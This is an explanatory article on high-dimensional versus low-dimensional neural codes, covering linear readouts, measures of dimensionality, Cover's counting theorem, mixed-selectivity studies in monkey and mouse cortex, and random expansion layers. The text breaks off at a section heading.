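# High-dimensional random expansion and low-dimensional redundant codes in neural networks: linear readout, generalisation and robustness

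## Representations, linear readouts and what dimensionality means

A neural network, whether a brain area or a layer of an artificial network, holds information about its inputs in the joint activity of many units. A unit is a neuron, or a node that computes one number from the numbers it receives. The pattern of activity that an input evokes across the units is the network's representation of that input. How these patterns lie relative to one another matters because later stages have access to the input only through them.

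Neural codes range between two extremes. At one extreme, a network spreads its inputs over many random nonlinear units, so that each input evokes a distinct pattern and a simple downstream unit can learn almost any way of sorting the inputs. At the other, many units carry the same few variables, so the errors of single units average out and what a downstream unit learns in one situation tends to hold in another. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers call these codes high-dimensional and low-dimensional. However, "dimension" has several technical meanings in this literature, and a code can be high-dimensional in one sense and low-dimensional in another.

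### Activity as points in space

When N units respond to an input, their N activity levels are the coordinates of a point in a space with N axes. Inputs that evoke similar activity patterns give neighbouring points. Repeating an input does not give exactly the same point, because part of each neuron's activity varies between presentations. This variation, called noise, spreads the responses to one input into a small cloud around their average.

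A linear readout is a downstream unit that multiplies each activity r by a weight w, adds up the products and responds if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N > θ

The points where the sum equals θ form a line for two units, a plane for three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane for more. The readout responds to all points on one side of this boundary. Training the readout means finding weights and a threshold that put the boundary in the right place, without changing the representation.

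Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, defend the linear readout as a conservative test of a code. Single units can easily compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold, so a brain could extract whatever a linear readout can. Total information is a much weaker criterion. The retina, for example, holds all the information an animal needs to recognise an object, but extracting it takes a very elaborate circuit, the rest of the visual system. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, readily accept the linear readout for early sensory and late motor areas, but see no prior reason to assume that the brain relies on experimenters' linear decoders in the areas between.

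A readout learns a decision rule, or dichotomy, which divides the inputs into those that should make it respond and those that should not. Experiments usually define rules over conditions, where a condition is one combination of the task-relevant variables, such as "blue and triangular". Each of P conditions can go into either class, so there are 2^P rules. A balanced rule puts half of the conditions in each class.

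A readout that has learned a rule can be tested on three kinds of new data. A new trial is a condition from its training with fresh noise. A new input is one it has not seen, such as a new photograph of a cat after training on other photographs of cats. A new condition is a combination of variables left out of its training. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, distinguish new trials from new conditions because a code with entirely random patterns allows good performance on new trials but only chance performance on new conditions. They call accuracy on the left-out conditions cross-condition generalisation performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of training a readout to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes,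 then testing it on blue ones.

### Four conditions and sixteen rules

Those shapes are enough to show what dimensionality buys. Let a stand for shape, with a = +1 for a triangle and −1 for a circle, and let b stand for colour, with b = +1 for blue and −1 for red. Take a network with just two units, one whose activity equals a and one whose activity equals b. (Negative activity here means activity below average.) The four conditions then lie at the corners of a square:

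| Condition | Unit 1 (a) | Unit 2 (b) | Optional unit 3 (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Red triangle | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Red circle | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Four conditions allow 2⁴ = 16 rules, and a linear readout can implement 14 of them. Two put all four conditions in the same class, which a readout can do with a very high or very low threshold. Eight separate one condition from the other three, and a line can always cut off one corner of a square. The remaining four of the 14 classify by shape alone or colour alone, with either assignment of responses, and a line through the middle of the square separates the classes.

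The remaining two are exclusive-or (XOR) and its opposite. XOR requires a response to the red triangle and the blue circle, at diagonally opposite corners, and silence for the other two. No line can do this, because the conditions on the threshold θ contradict each other. Responding to the red triangle requires w₁ − w₂ > θ, and responding to the blue circle requires −w₁ + w₂ > θ. Adding these gives 0 > 2θ, so the threshold must be negative. Silence for the blue triangle requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, and silence for the red circle requires −w₁ − w₂ ≤ θ. Adding these gives 0 ≤ 2θ, so the threshold cannot be negative.

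Adding the third unit, whose activity is the product a × b, raises two of the corners and lowers the other two, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear readout can now solve XOR with a weight of −1 on the third unit, zero weights on the other two and a threshold of zero. It can also implement the other 15 rules. If the desired output y is +1 for "respond" and −1 for "stay silent", any rule can be written as y = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab, where w₀ is the average of y over the four conditions, w₁ is the average of y × a, and so on. For example, the rule "respond only to the blue triangle" is y = −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab, which is +1 for the blue triangle and −1 for the other three conditions.

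Animals meet rules of the XOR form. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse that smells a fruit on a companion's breath and afterwards prefers that fruit to another. The right choice depends on whether the smell and the fruit match, so neither is enough on its own. With only four conditions, a linear readout of a flat code fails on just two rules. As the number of conditions grows, most rules come to need high dimensionality.

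The third unit makes generalisation worse in this example. Suppose a readout learns to recognise triangles from blue shapes only. On the square, the line midway between the blue triangle and the blue circle also separates the red triangle from the red circle, so the rule carries over to red shapes. On the tetrahedron, the plane midway between the two blue points is r₁ + r₃ = 0. The sum is 1 − 1 = 0 for the red triangle and −1 + 1 = 0 for the red circle, so both lie on the plane and the readout cannot tell them apart.

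Halving the third unit's activity, to ab/2, gives a compromise between the two. After the same training on blue shapes, the readout's sum is ±1.25 for those shapes, +0.75 for the red triangle and −0.75 for the red circle, so it classifies both red shapes correctly. XOR remains separable, but each point lies only 0.5 from the dividing plane instead of 1, which leaves less room for noise. Bernardi and colleagues obtain the same compromise by distorting a square, and in simulations a wide range of distortions kept both advantages. They therefore treat the conflict between flexibility and generalisation as a common tendency, not a law.

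### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

The three units in the example illustrate how neuroscientists classify neurons by what drives them. A unit that responds to shape alone has pure selectivity. A unit with activity 0.6a + 0.8b has linear mixed selectivity, because it responds to both variables and its response is a weighted sum of them. The unit that computes a × b has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because no weighted sum of a and b reproduces its response. Its average responses to colour and to shape give no information about its response to a blue triangle.

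Tye and colleagues explain that researchers fit a regression that predicts a neuron's firing from the variables, then add products of the variables as predictors. If the products improve predictions on data held out from the fit, the neuron mixes the variables nonlinearly.

For a linear readout, only the step to nonlinear mixing matters. Replacing the two units of the square with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 rotates the square by 45 degrees, which leaves all distances and the 14 available rules unchanged. Pure and linear mixed codes differ in other ways. Tye and colleagues point out that pure selectivity uses less energy when activity cannot fall below zero, as with firing rates.

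The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is mixed if those are two variables and pure if the variable is praise. In the shapes example, if the basic variables are "shape" and "match" (the product a × b), the third unit becomes pure and the colour unit becomes nonlinear mixed, because b = a × (a × b). The tetrahedron does not change, so it is safer to reason about the geometry of the whole population.

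Neurons with mixed selectivity are common. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area that supports flexible behaviour, as tuned to mixtures of task aspects. Tye and colleagues regard pure selectivity as the exception in the cortex, found mostly where signals enter the sensory systems or leave the motor systems.

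The number of dimensions that nonlinear mixing can add depends on the number of conditions. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with k values each. A population of pure neurons spans at most 2k − 2 directions, however many neurons it has, while the k² conditions could in principle span k² − 1. For ten values each, that is 18 directions compared with 99. Filling the gap requires neurons that mix the variables in different ways, since a thousand copies of the a × b unit add only one direction.

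### Four numbers that people call dimensionality

So far "dimension" has meant the number of directions that the points occupy. Researchers use at least four different counts.

The largest measure of dimensionality is the number of units, N. Jazayeri and Ostojic call it the ambient dimensionality and note that it describes the space of all possible patterns, so it does not depend on the structure of the activity.

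The embedding dimensionality is the number of linear directions that the activity occupies. The square has an embedding dimensionality of 2 and the tetrahedron 3, the maximum for four points. (Fusi and colleagues also count the offset from the origin, which makes their maximum 4.) For noise-free activity, this is the rank of the activity matrix after subtracting each unit's mean. Noise inflates the rank by moving points slightly in every direction. Researchers therefore usually use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most and ranks them by variance. They then count how many directions they need to reach some share of the total variance, commonly 80%. This threshold is arbitrary, and the measured dimensionality depends on it.

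The participation ratio avoids a cut-off. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is D. If those D variances are unequal, the ratio is smaller, so it never exceeds the rank. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count because a tiny extra eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

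The tetrahedron has eigenvalues (1, 1, 1), because each unit has variance 1 and no two units are correlated. Its participation ratio is 3²/3 = 3. Multiplying the shape unit's activity by √8 (about 2.8) changes the eigenvalues to (8, 1, 1) and lowers the participation ratio to 10²/66, or about 1.5. The rank is still 3, while the embedding dimensionality by the 80% criterion is 1, because the first direction accounts for 80% of the variance. The three measures give different values for the same representation, and all three are correct.

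A linear readout can undo the stretching by dividing one weight by 2.8, so all 16 rules remain available even though the participation ratio is 1.5. The low ratio means that most of the variance lies along one direction, and noise strong enough to blur colour would still leave shape readable. How well the ratio predicts the number of usable rules depends on the noise. The accuracy of the ratio also depends on the noise, and it falls when an experimenter samples too few units or inputs.

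In a redundant code, N can be much larger than the rank and the participation ratio. If 100 units copy a and another 100 copy b, N is 200, but only two eigenvalues are nonzero, both equal to 100, so the rank and the participation ratio are both 2.

The intrinsic dimensionality is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the surface where the activity lies, even if that surface bends. It can differ from the embedding dimensionality. In the running example, if shape and colour vary smoothly, a and b can take any value between −1 and +1. With the third unit present, the activity then fills a saddle-shaped sheet whose height is a × b. The values of a and b locate any point on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimensionality is 2. No plane contains the sheet, so its embedding dimensionality is 3. If all values of a and b are equally likely, its participation ratio is 49/19,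 about 2.6.

### A ring that fills many dimensions

The saddle spans one more dimension than its intrinsic dimensionality, but codes that are common in brains can span far more. For example, a population might represent a direction on a circle, such as the way an animal is facing. Each unit's firing peaks at a preferred direction and falls off as the animal turns away from it. One angle determines the activity of every unit, so the activity patterns form a closed loop with an intrinsic dimensionality of 1.

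As the animal turns, activity shifts from one unit to its neighbour, so the loop bends away from the first unit's axis and towards the next. If the bumps are narrow, patterns for distant headings share no active units, and the loop bends into nearly every dimension of the activity space. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, calculated the dimensionality for Gaussian bumps. Because all units have the same tuning curve, only shifted, the principal components of the population are waves around the circle. The eigenvalue of the wave with p cycles is proportional to exp(−4π²σ²p²), where σ is the width of the bump as a fraction of the full circle. The eigenvalues therefore decay slowly when bumps are narrow, and about 0.44/σ components are needed for 95% of the variance.

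A bump 18 degrees wide has σ = 0.05, which gives nine components, while a bump 3.6 degrees wide gives about 44. The participation ratio follows from the same eigenvalues and is a little over 7 for the 18-degree bump.

| Activity | Units | Embedding dimensionality | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle (a, b, a × b) | 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Square, each variable copied 100 times | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
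| Ring of 1,000 units, 18-degree bumps | 1,000 | 9 (95% of variance) | about 7 | 1 |

(The copied square has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2 if a and b vary smoothly.)

The gap widens quickly as the number of variables grows. For Gaussian tuning to eight variables at once, De and Chaudhuri find that even broad bumps need more than 600,000 components to reach 95%. Their calculation leaves out noise, which would only add directions. It also assumes many similar units that cover the space evenly, whereas a recording of N units can show at most N dimensions.

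Neural recordings show the same distinction, though in less extreme form. Jazayeri and Ostojic discuss an experiment on head-direction cells, neurons in the mouse thalamus that track where the head points. The cells' joint activity lay on a ring, both while the mice foraged and during dreaming sleep, and position on the ring gave the head direction. The ring has one intrinsic dimension, but it was twisted like an elastic band and spanned many linear dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that artificial recurrent networks trained on a set of cognitive tasks also had embedding dimensionalities well above their intrinsic ones. Intrinsic dimensionality varied less between training runs than embedding dimensionality did.

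The twisting affects both how well a downstream unit generalises and which rules it can implement. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* describes a thought experiment in which a linear readout learns to tell the top of a ring from the bottom using only points on the left half, and is then tested on the right half. If the ring lies flat in a plane, the dividing line extends across and the readout succeeds. If the ring bends through many dimensions, the boundary learned on the left is of little use on the right. Bending helps, however, when the rules need to be flexible. A linear readout can only split a flat ring into two arcs, but it can pick out several separate arcs of a ring made of narrow bumps by giving positive weights to the units that prefer them.

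### Grid cells and Perich's objection

Grid cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex give an example with two intrinsic dimensions. Each cell fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a hexagonal lattice over the floor. Cells in one module share the same lattice spacing, so the module's activity pattern repeats as the rat walks in a straight line along either of two lattice directions. The patterns therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

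Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of cells at once and looked for this shape. In one module of 149 grid cells, they kept the first six principal components, which explained a particularly large share of the variance, and used a nonlinear method to reduce those six to three dimensions. The result looked like a doughnut. To check this without relying on visual judgement, they counted the holes in the cloud of points. All six modules matched a torus, with one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in an open arena better than the rat's position on the floor did.

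The six dimensions may come from the hexagonal pattern. A hexagonal map is roughly the sum of three plane waves, 60 degrees apart, and each wave takes up two linear directions, one for its sine and one for its cosine.

In *Dimensionality*, an essay for neuroscientists, Perich (2026) argues that there are at least three valid answers for the dimensionality of grid-cell activity: more than a hundred for the recorded neurons, about six for the linear subspace and two for the surface of the torus. Perich compares the torus to an origami crane. The paper is still a two-dimensional sheet, which a reader must unfold to read the text, but finding the wings requires the three-dimensional shape. Similarly, a population of 1,000 neurons might need 900 principal components and still have a simple structure within them. People who disagree about whether a brain area is "high-dimensional" or "low-dimensional"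 may therefore be referring to two different quantities, and Perich fears that these disputes will distract the field.

Even the intrinsic dimension depends on which variables the analyst includes. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* fits grid-cell activity to running speed as well as location and obtains a surface with three intrinsic dimensions, whose cross-section at each fixed speed is torus-like.

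Perich's warning is sound when "dimensionality" is used without qualification, but it has less force once a question specifies which kind is meant. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimensionality reflects which variables a population encodes, and that embedding dimensionality reflects how the circuit processes them. A linear readout can only divide population activity with a flat boundary, so embedding dimensionality governs which rules it can implement. Intrinsic dimensionality matters more for asking what the population represents.

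A random expansion raises the embedding dimensionality well above the number of underlying variables, whereas a redundant code keeps it near that number as N grows. In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) place random patterns at one extreme, with high flexibility and poor generalisation, and patterns along a single line at the other, with low flexibility and good generalisation. Codes that give each variable its own direction, like the square, lie in between.

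The contrast between the two kinds of code raises three practical questions. The first is how fast a readout can learn a new rule from each code, measured either in weight updates (learning speed) or in labelled examples (sample efficiency). A code that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. The second is how well each code withstands noise and lets a readout apply a learned rule to new conditions. The third is how to measure the dimensionality of a learned representation from a limited sample of the network's units and inputs.

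## How many decision rules a linear readout can implement

A readout can learn a rule only if some setting of its weights and threshold implements it. For two shapes and two colours, activity patterns arranged in a flat square allowed 14 of the 16 rules, and patterns arranged in a tetrahedron allowed all 16. Checking rules one at a time soon becomes impractical, because ten conditions have 1,024 rules and 24 conditions have 16.8 million. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover published a theorem that gives the number of implementable (linearly separable) rules from only the number of conditions P and the number of dimensions D that they occupy.

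### Cover's counting theorem

The theorem assumes points in general position. In three dimensions, for example, this means that no line holds three of them and no plane holds four. The argument adds the points one at a time. Suppose a boundary already sorts P points according to some rule, and a new point arrives. The boundary leaves it on one side or the other, so the old rule extends to at least one rule for P + 1 points. It extends to two if some boundary for the old rule passes exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one of its adjustable numbers, so such boundaries can sort the other P points in only as many ways as a free boundary could in D − 1 dimensions. If R(P, D) is the number of separable rules, then

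R(P + 1, D) = R(P, D) + R(P, D − 1)

A single point allows two rules. With no dimensions at all, only the threshold is left, and it puts every point in the same class, which again gives two rules. Working up from these values leads to

R(P, D) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose D)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. For the four corners of the square this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as before. For eight conditions it gives:

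| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable rules out of 256 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 198 | 240 | 254 | 256 |

With eight conditions, a linear readout can implement exactly half of the rules in three dimensions and all of them in seven. For P conditions in D dimensions, the share of separable rules equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most D heads, and seven tosses give at most three heads half the time. A readout in D dimensions has D + 1 weights, counting the threshold, and the share is one half whenever P is twice that number, so a linear readout is said to have a capacity of two conditions per weight. In large networks, the share falls abruptly around this capacity. With 100 weights, a readout can implement practically every rule for 150 conditions, half of the rules for 200, and fewer than one in a thousand for 250.

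The capacity applies to rules picked at random. A linear readout can implement some particular rules, such as "respond if unit 1 is active", for any number of conditions.

### Eight conditions on a cube

Experimenters usually build conditions by combining variables, so the points are not in general position. If the shapes example also includes size, with c = +1 for large and −1 for small, and each of the three variables has its own unit, the eight conditions lie at the corners of a cube. The four conditions on each face share a plane. This can only lower the number of rules a linear readout can implement, so 128 becomes an upper limit.

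A plane can cut off no corners of the cube (1 way), one corner (8 ways), the two ends of an edge (12), three corners of a face (24) or four corners (14). Swapping the two classes doubles the count in every case except the last, where the 14 already include both versions. The total is 2 × (1 + 8 + 12 + 24) + 14 = 104 rules.

The loss is heaviest among balanced rules. Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, counting a rule and its class-swapped version as one, and a linear readout of the cube can implement only seven of these. Three of the seven classify by a single variable. The other four are majority rules, such as "respond if at least two of triangle, blue and large are true", or the same rule with one property reversed. The share of all rules that a linear readout can implement shrinks as variables are added. It can implement 1,882 of 65,536 rules for four binary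 variables, and 94,572 of 4.3 billion for five.

Shifting the corners of a cube slightly, so that no four lie in one plane, raises the number of decision rules a linear readout can implement from 104 to 128, however small the shifts are. But the boundary for each of the 24 extra rules must fit in a gap no wider than the shifts, so a little noise makes those rules useless.

Brains can solve rules that a linear readout of the cube cannot implement. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From sensory to perceptual manifolds*, analysed the activity of 93 neurons in V2, an early visual area, while two monkeys judged whether an illusory edge made by moving dots tilted left or right. The eight stimuli combined three binary features: the dots moved horizontally or vertically, outwards or inwards, and in a clockwise-like or anticlockwise-like arrangement. The tilt depends on the product of all three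 features, so changing any one of them reverses the answer. The monkeys were right on more than 90% of trials when all the dots moved coherently. A linear readout of the neurons could decode each of the three features, and about 30 milliseconds later it could also decode the tilt. Ma and colleagues conclude that the activity expands from three dimensions to seven.

Eight points can span at most seven dimensions, which correspond to the three features, the three products of two features, and the product of all three. Tilt needs only the last of these. Adding one unit that computes a × b × c gives the cube four dimensions and makes 146 rules separable, but these include only 8 of the 35 balanced rules, one more than before. An animal that has to solve one difficult rule can therefore use a code with fewer dimensions than one that supports every rule.

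### Measuring shattering dimensionality

In learning theory, a classifier "shatters" a set of points if it can implement every decision rule over them. Shattering dimensionality measures how close a code comes to allowing this, and researchers calculate it in different ways.

Rigotti and colleagues count the rules that a linear readout can implement, N_c, and take the logarithm:

d = log₂ N_c

The measure d is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules a linear readout can implement. For c conditions its maximum is c, one more than the number of dimensions c points can span, because the readout's threshold adds one. It differs from the embedding dimensionality. For example, the corners of a cube span three dimensions, but a linear readout can implement 104 rules on them, so d is log₂ 104, or 6.7. Near its maximum, d also changes little when dimensions are lost. By Cover's formula, a linear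 readout can implement 95% of all rules on 24 conditions in general position in only 15 dimensions, which gives a d of 23.9.

Bernardi and colleagues instead train a readout on each balanced rule, test it on new trials and average the accuracies. The average ranges from 50% (chance) to 100%. Unlike the count, it falls gradually as noise grows, and a rule that works for most but not all conditions still counts in part. A variant is the fraction of balanced rules that a readout gets right on more than a chosen percentage of trials.

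The differences show up on the cube when there is very little noise and each readout's weights point from the average pattern of one class to that of the other. The seven separable balanced rules reach 100%. Another 24 reach 75%, because the readout gets six of the eight conditions right, or gets four right and guesses on the other four. The remaining four rules, the three XORs of two variables and the three-way product, stay at chance because their two classes have the same average pattern. Mean accuracy is 77%, and 31 of the 35 rules pass a 65% criterion.

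| Code for eight conditions | Dimensions | Separable rules (of 256) | d | Separable balanced rules (of 35) | Mean accuracy, balanced rules | Balanced rules above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 3 | 104 | 6.7 | 7 | 77% | 31 |
| Cube and the product a × b × c | 4 | 146 | 7.2 | 8 | 79% | 32 |
| Cube and all four products | 7 | 256 | 8 | 35 | 100% | 35 |

A code can therefore meet a lenient criterion on nine out of ten balanced rules and still fail on at least one condition in most of them.

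### Counting rules in the monkey prefrontal cortex

Rigotti and colleagues applied the counting measure to 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two different objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks it then had to recognise the sequence, and in others to reproduce it with eye movements. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

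Rigotti and colleagues trained readouts on some trials, tested them on others, and estimated how many of the 16.8 million rules generalised to the test trials. Checking only whether the average patterns were separable would have been uninformative, because with 237 neurons and 24 conditions even averages of pure noise are in general position, which makes every rule separable.

The count rose towards its maximum, which corresponds to d = 24, as they added neurons. For comparison, they simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise. This simulated population stayed below eight dimensions because purely selective neurons can span only seven directions here, three for each object position and one for the task.

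The populations larger than 237 neurons were partly artificial. Rigotti and colleagues made new neurons by relabelling the objects, for example by using a recorded neuron's responses to A, B, C and D as the new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this added no artificial dimensions, and relabelling cannot turn a linearly selective neuron into a nonlinear one. But the method assumes that every kind of response exists for every object. If one recorded neuron prefers object C as the first object in recognition blocks, the enlarged population also contains matching neurons for A, B and D, whether or not the monkey has them. They also combined neurons recorded at different times as if they had been active together, though they report that losing the correlations between them hardly affected decoding. The maximum is therefore best read as an estimate for a large population with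 a balanced mix of responses. The gap between the recorded neurons and the purely selective ones depends much less on these assumptions.

Rigotti and colleagues linked d to behaviour by comparing correct and error trials. Only the recall task had enough errors for this, which left 12 conditions and 121 neurons. On correct trials d was close to its maximum of 12, and on error trials it was significantly lower. A readout could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had not forgotten them. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each neuron's response removed the difference in d, but subtracting the linear part did not. Rigotti and colleagues also ruled out differences in average firing rate, single-neuron variability and coding level as explanations.

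This is the study's best evidence that separability matters to the animal, but it is a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled influences may disturb the nonlinear responses more than the linear ones, and describe nonlinear mixed selectivity as "most useful but also most fragile". A lapse of attention could then cause both the error and the drop in dimensionality, without the drop causing the error. Ruling this out would require disrupting the nonlinear component directly and observing the monkey's choices.

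### Forty-three areas of the mouse cortex

One would expect flexible codes in the prefrontal cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked across the whole cortex, using public recordings of 13,733 neurons in 43 cortical regions (more than 14,000 neurons in later versions of the paper). The recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose laboratories all train mice on the same task. The mouse turns a wheel to bring a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen. The stimulus appears on one side in 80% of trials, and the favoured side changes from block to block.

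They first asked whether neurons fall into specialised groups. For each neuron they estimated how strongly its firing depended on eight variables, including the stimulus, the block, the choice and the movement of the whiskers. They then looked for clusters of neurons with similar profiles. Because clustering algorithms can find clusters even in data that has none, they compared the results with artificial data that had the same means and correlations but no clusters. Only three regions were more clustered than the artificial data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch.

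Posani and colleagues did find clusters when they pooled neurons from the whole cortex. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's press release on the version that *Nature* published in 2026, Posani compares this to a map of voters, with clear regional blocs but mixed opinions within each.

Clustering limits dimensionality, because k groups of identical neurons amount to only k neurons. Posani and colleagues extended this to imperfect groups. For M conditions and k randomly placed groups, with a spread σ of responses within each group, the highest possible participation ratio is

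M × k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

With 16 conditions and four groups of identical neurons, the formula gives a participation ratio of 64/21, or about 3. With σ = 1, the ratio rises to 256/33, or nearly 8. When fitted to each region, the formula predicted the measured participation ratios well (regression slope 1.03), which increased from sensory towards cognitive regions.

Shattering dimensionality, however, was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, sensory or cognitive. A code can have a low participation ratio and still let a linear readout implement every rule, as the stretched tetrahedron did. But the 0.9 depends on two choices in the analysis.

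One choice is which conditions to count. Posani and colleagues began with 16, defined by the side and contrast of the stimulus, the block and whisker movement. In each region, they merged conditions that a readout could not tell apart, which left between 5 and 16, with more in the cognitive regions. Merging does not guarantee a high score, since eight points on a line are all distinguishable from one another but still allow only 16 of 256 rules. However, it does change what the score means. Five conditions have 32 possible rules and 16 have 65,536, so two regions with equal scores can support very different numbers of rules. *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026) accordingly describes separability as maximal "when accounting for information that is actually encoded in each area".

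The score also depends on the criterion, which counted a rule as implementable if the readout was right on at least 65% of trials. By this criterion the cube would score 31 out of 35, or 0.89, although only seven of its balanced rules are linearly separable. A score of 0.9 therefore does not show that a region could support 90% of rules without systematic errors on some condition, because a code that gets most conditions right under most rules could also score about 0.9. The word "highly" in the later title is easier to defend than the 2024 phrase "always high-dimensional".

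### From separable to useful

Fusi, who worked on both the monkey and the mouse study, concludes from such codes in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*: "You don't have to relearn every time you switch to a different task." This is true of the representation. The neurons that feed the readout can stay as they are, because suitable weights already exist for each rule. But the readout still has to find those weights, unless it learned them earlier or another readout already has them. Cover's theorem counts the rules for which suitable weights exist, not the weight updates or labelled examples needed to find them.

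A code that allows every rule also makes it harder to generalise to untrained conditions. If all 2^24 rules over 24 conditions are separable, the correct answers for 23 conditions leave both answers possible for the last one. Rigotti and colleagues did train a simulated readout on a new, invented task using the recorded activity, which is evidence that a readout can find the weights, at least when an experimenter supplies the correct answers.

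The count also doesn't depend on the distances between points. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that their measure of separability stays the same under any linear map, with or without a shift, that keeps distinct points distinct. Using such a map to stretch or rotate a code, or to copy it into a thousand more units, therefore leaves the set of separable rules unchanged. If the responses of the tetrahedron's third unit shrink to a thousandth of their size, all 16 rules remain separable, but almost any noise makes the XOR readout fail. Testing readouts on single trials, as both studies did, guards against counting rules that fail with so little noise. The result then applies only to the noise level and number of neurons in that experiment, and a downstream neuron with a different number of inputs could do better or worse.

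It is also unclear how much of this flexibility the mice used. They had trained extensively on one fairly simple task, which Posani and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study, and they never had to follow the arbitrary rules used to test the readouts. High separability may also arise without serving a purpose. Posani and colleagues note that random nonlinear projections already produce high-dimensional activity, and that a network with random connections and properly tuned parameters probably starts out close to the maximum. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to collect the recordings, says in The Transmitter that a brain is easier to organise if its wiring does not have to be precise. If so, near-maximal separability is roughly what one should expect from an unspecialised cortex, and finding it is weak evidence that evolution or learning selected it for flexibility.

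## How random projections raise dimensionality, and what they do to noise

A network can reach high dimensionality without training. The simplest circuit that does this is random expansion, in which N inputs feed a larger layer of M units through fixed random weights. Each unit sums its weighted inputs and applies a threshold. The units' activities, called random features, feed a linear readout, and learning changes only the readout's weights.

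Several brain circuits expand a small set of inputs onto many more neurons. In the fruit fly, signals from about 50 types of odour receptor reach roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020, *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*). These cells sit in the mushroom body, the insect's centre for associative memory, and each takes input from only five to ten of these types. The readout from Kenyon cells changes with learning. For example, pairing an odour with reward weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto output neurons that drive avoidance (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024, *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*). The cerebellum has the same layout on a larger scale. In a standard estimate for the region that serves one output neuron, 7,000 input fibres feed 209,000 granule cells, each of which receives four inputs.

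### Why the layer needs a threshold

Random weights alone add no dimensions. Without a threshold, each new unit's activity is a weighted sum of the old activities, so if the inputs lie in a plane, the new patterns also lie in a plane, even with a million units.

The shapes example, with shape a and colour b each equal to +1 or −1, shows what the threshold changes. A unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 receives 1.4 for the blue triangle, 0.2 for the blue circle, −0.2 for the red triangle and −1.4 for the red circle. With a threshold of 1, it responds only to the blue triangle. If its response is 1 and its silence 0, its activity equals

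¼ + ¼a + ¼b + ¼ab

The last term is the product that the flat square lacked.

With a threshold of zero, the unit would only copy shape or colour, because opposite corners of the square produce opposite sums and the unit would respond to exactly one corner of each diagonal pair. With a threshold of 1 and weights whose squares add up to 1, almost every random unit responds to exactly one of the four conditions. A layer needs units for at least three different conditions to turn the square into a tetrahedron, and a layer of ten random units has them 99% of the time.

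### Random projections that compress

Random projections are better known for a second use, which is to reduce the number of dimensions while nearly preserving distances. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that a linear random projection can do this for all the distances within a set of points. For n points and a tolerated relative error ε, the number of dimensions required grows as log n divided by ε² and does not depend on the original number of dimensions. About 1,600 dimensions are enough to keep the squared distances among 1,000 points within 20% of their original values, whether the points started with ten thousand coordinates or ten million.

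Compression by random projection uses no threshold because it is meant to preserve the geometry of the inputs, whereas random expansion uses one to distort the distances between them. *Why Neural Networks Work* (2022) describes a random projection with more outputs than inputs as expanding the dimensionality, even before a second step keeps only the largest outputs. The projection increases the number of units, but only the second step increases the embedding dimensionality. Without thresholds, 2,000 Kenyon cells would hold a redundant, nearly undistorted copy of their 50 inputs.

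### How far the dimension can rise

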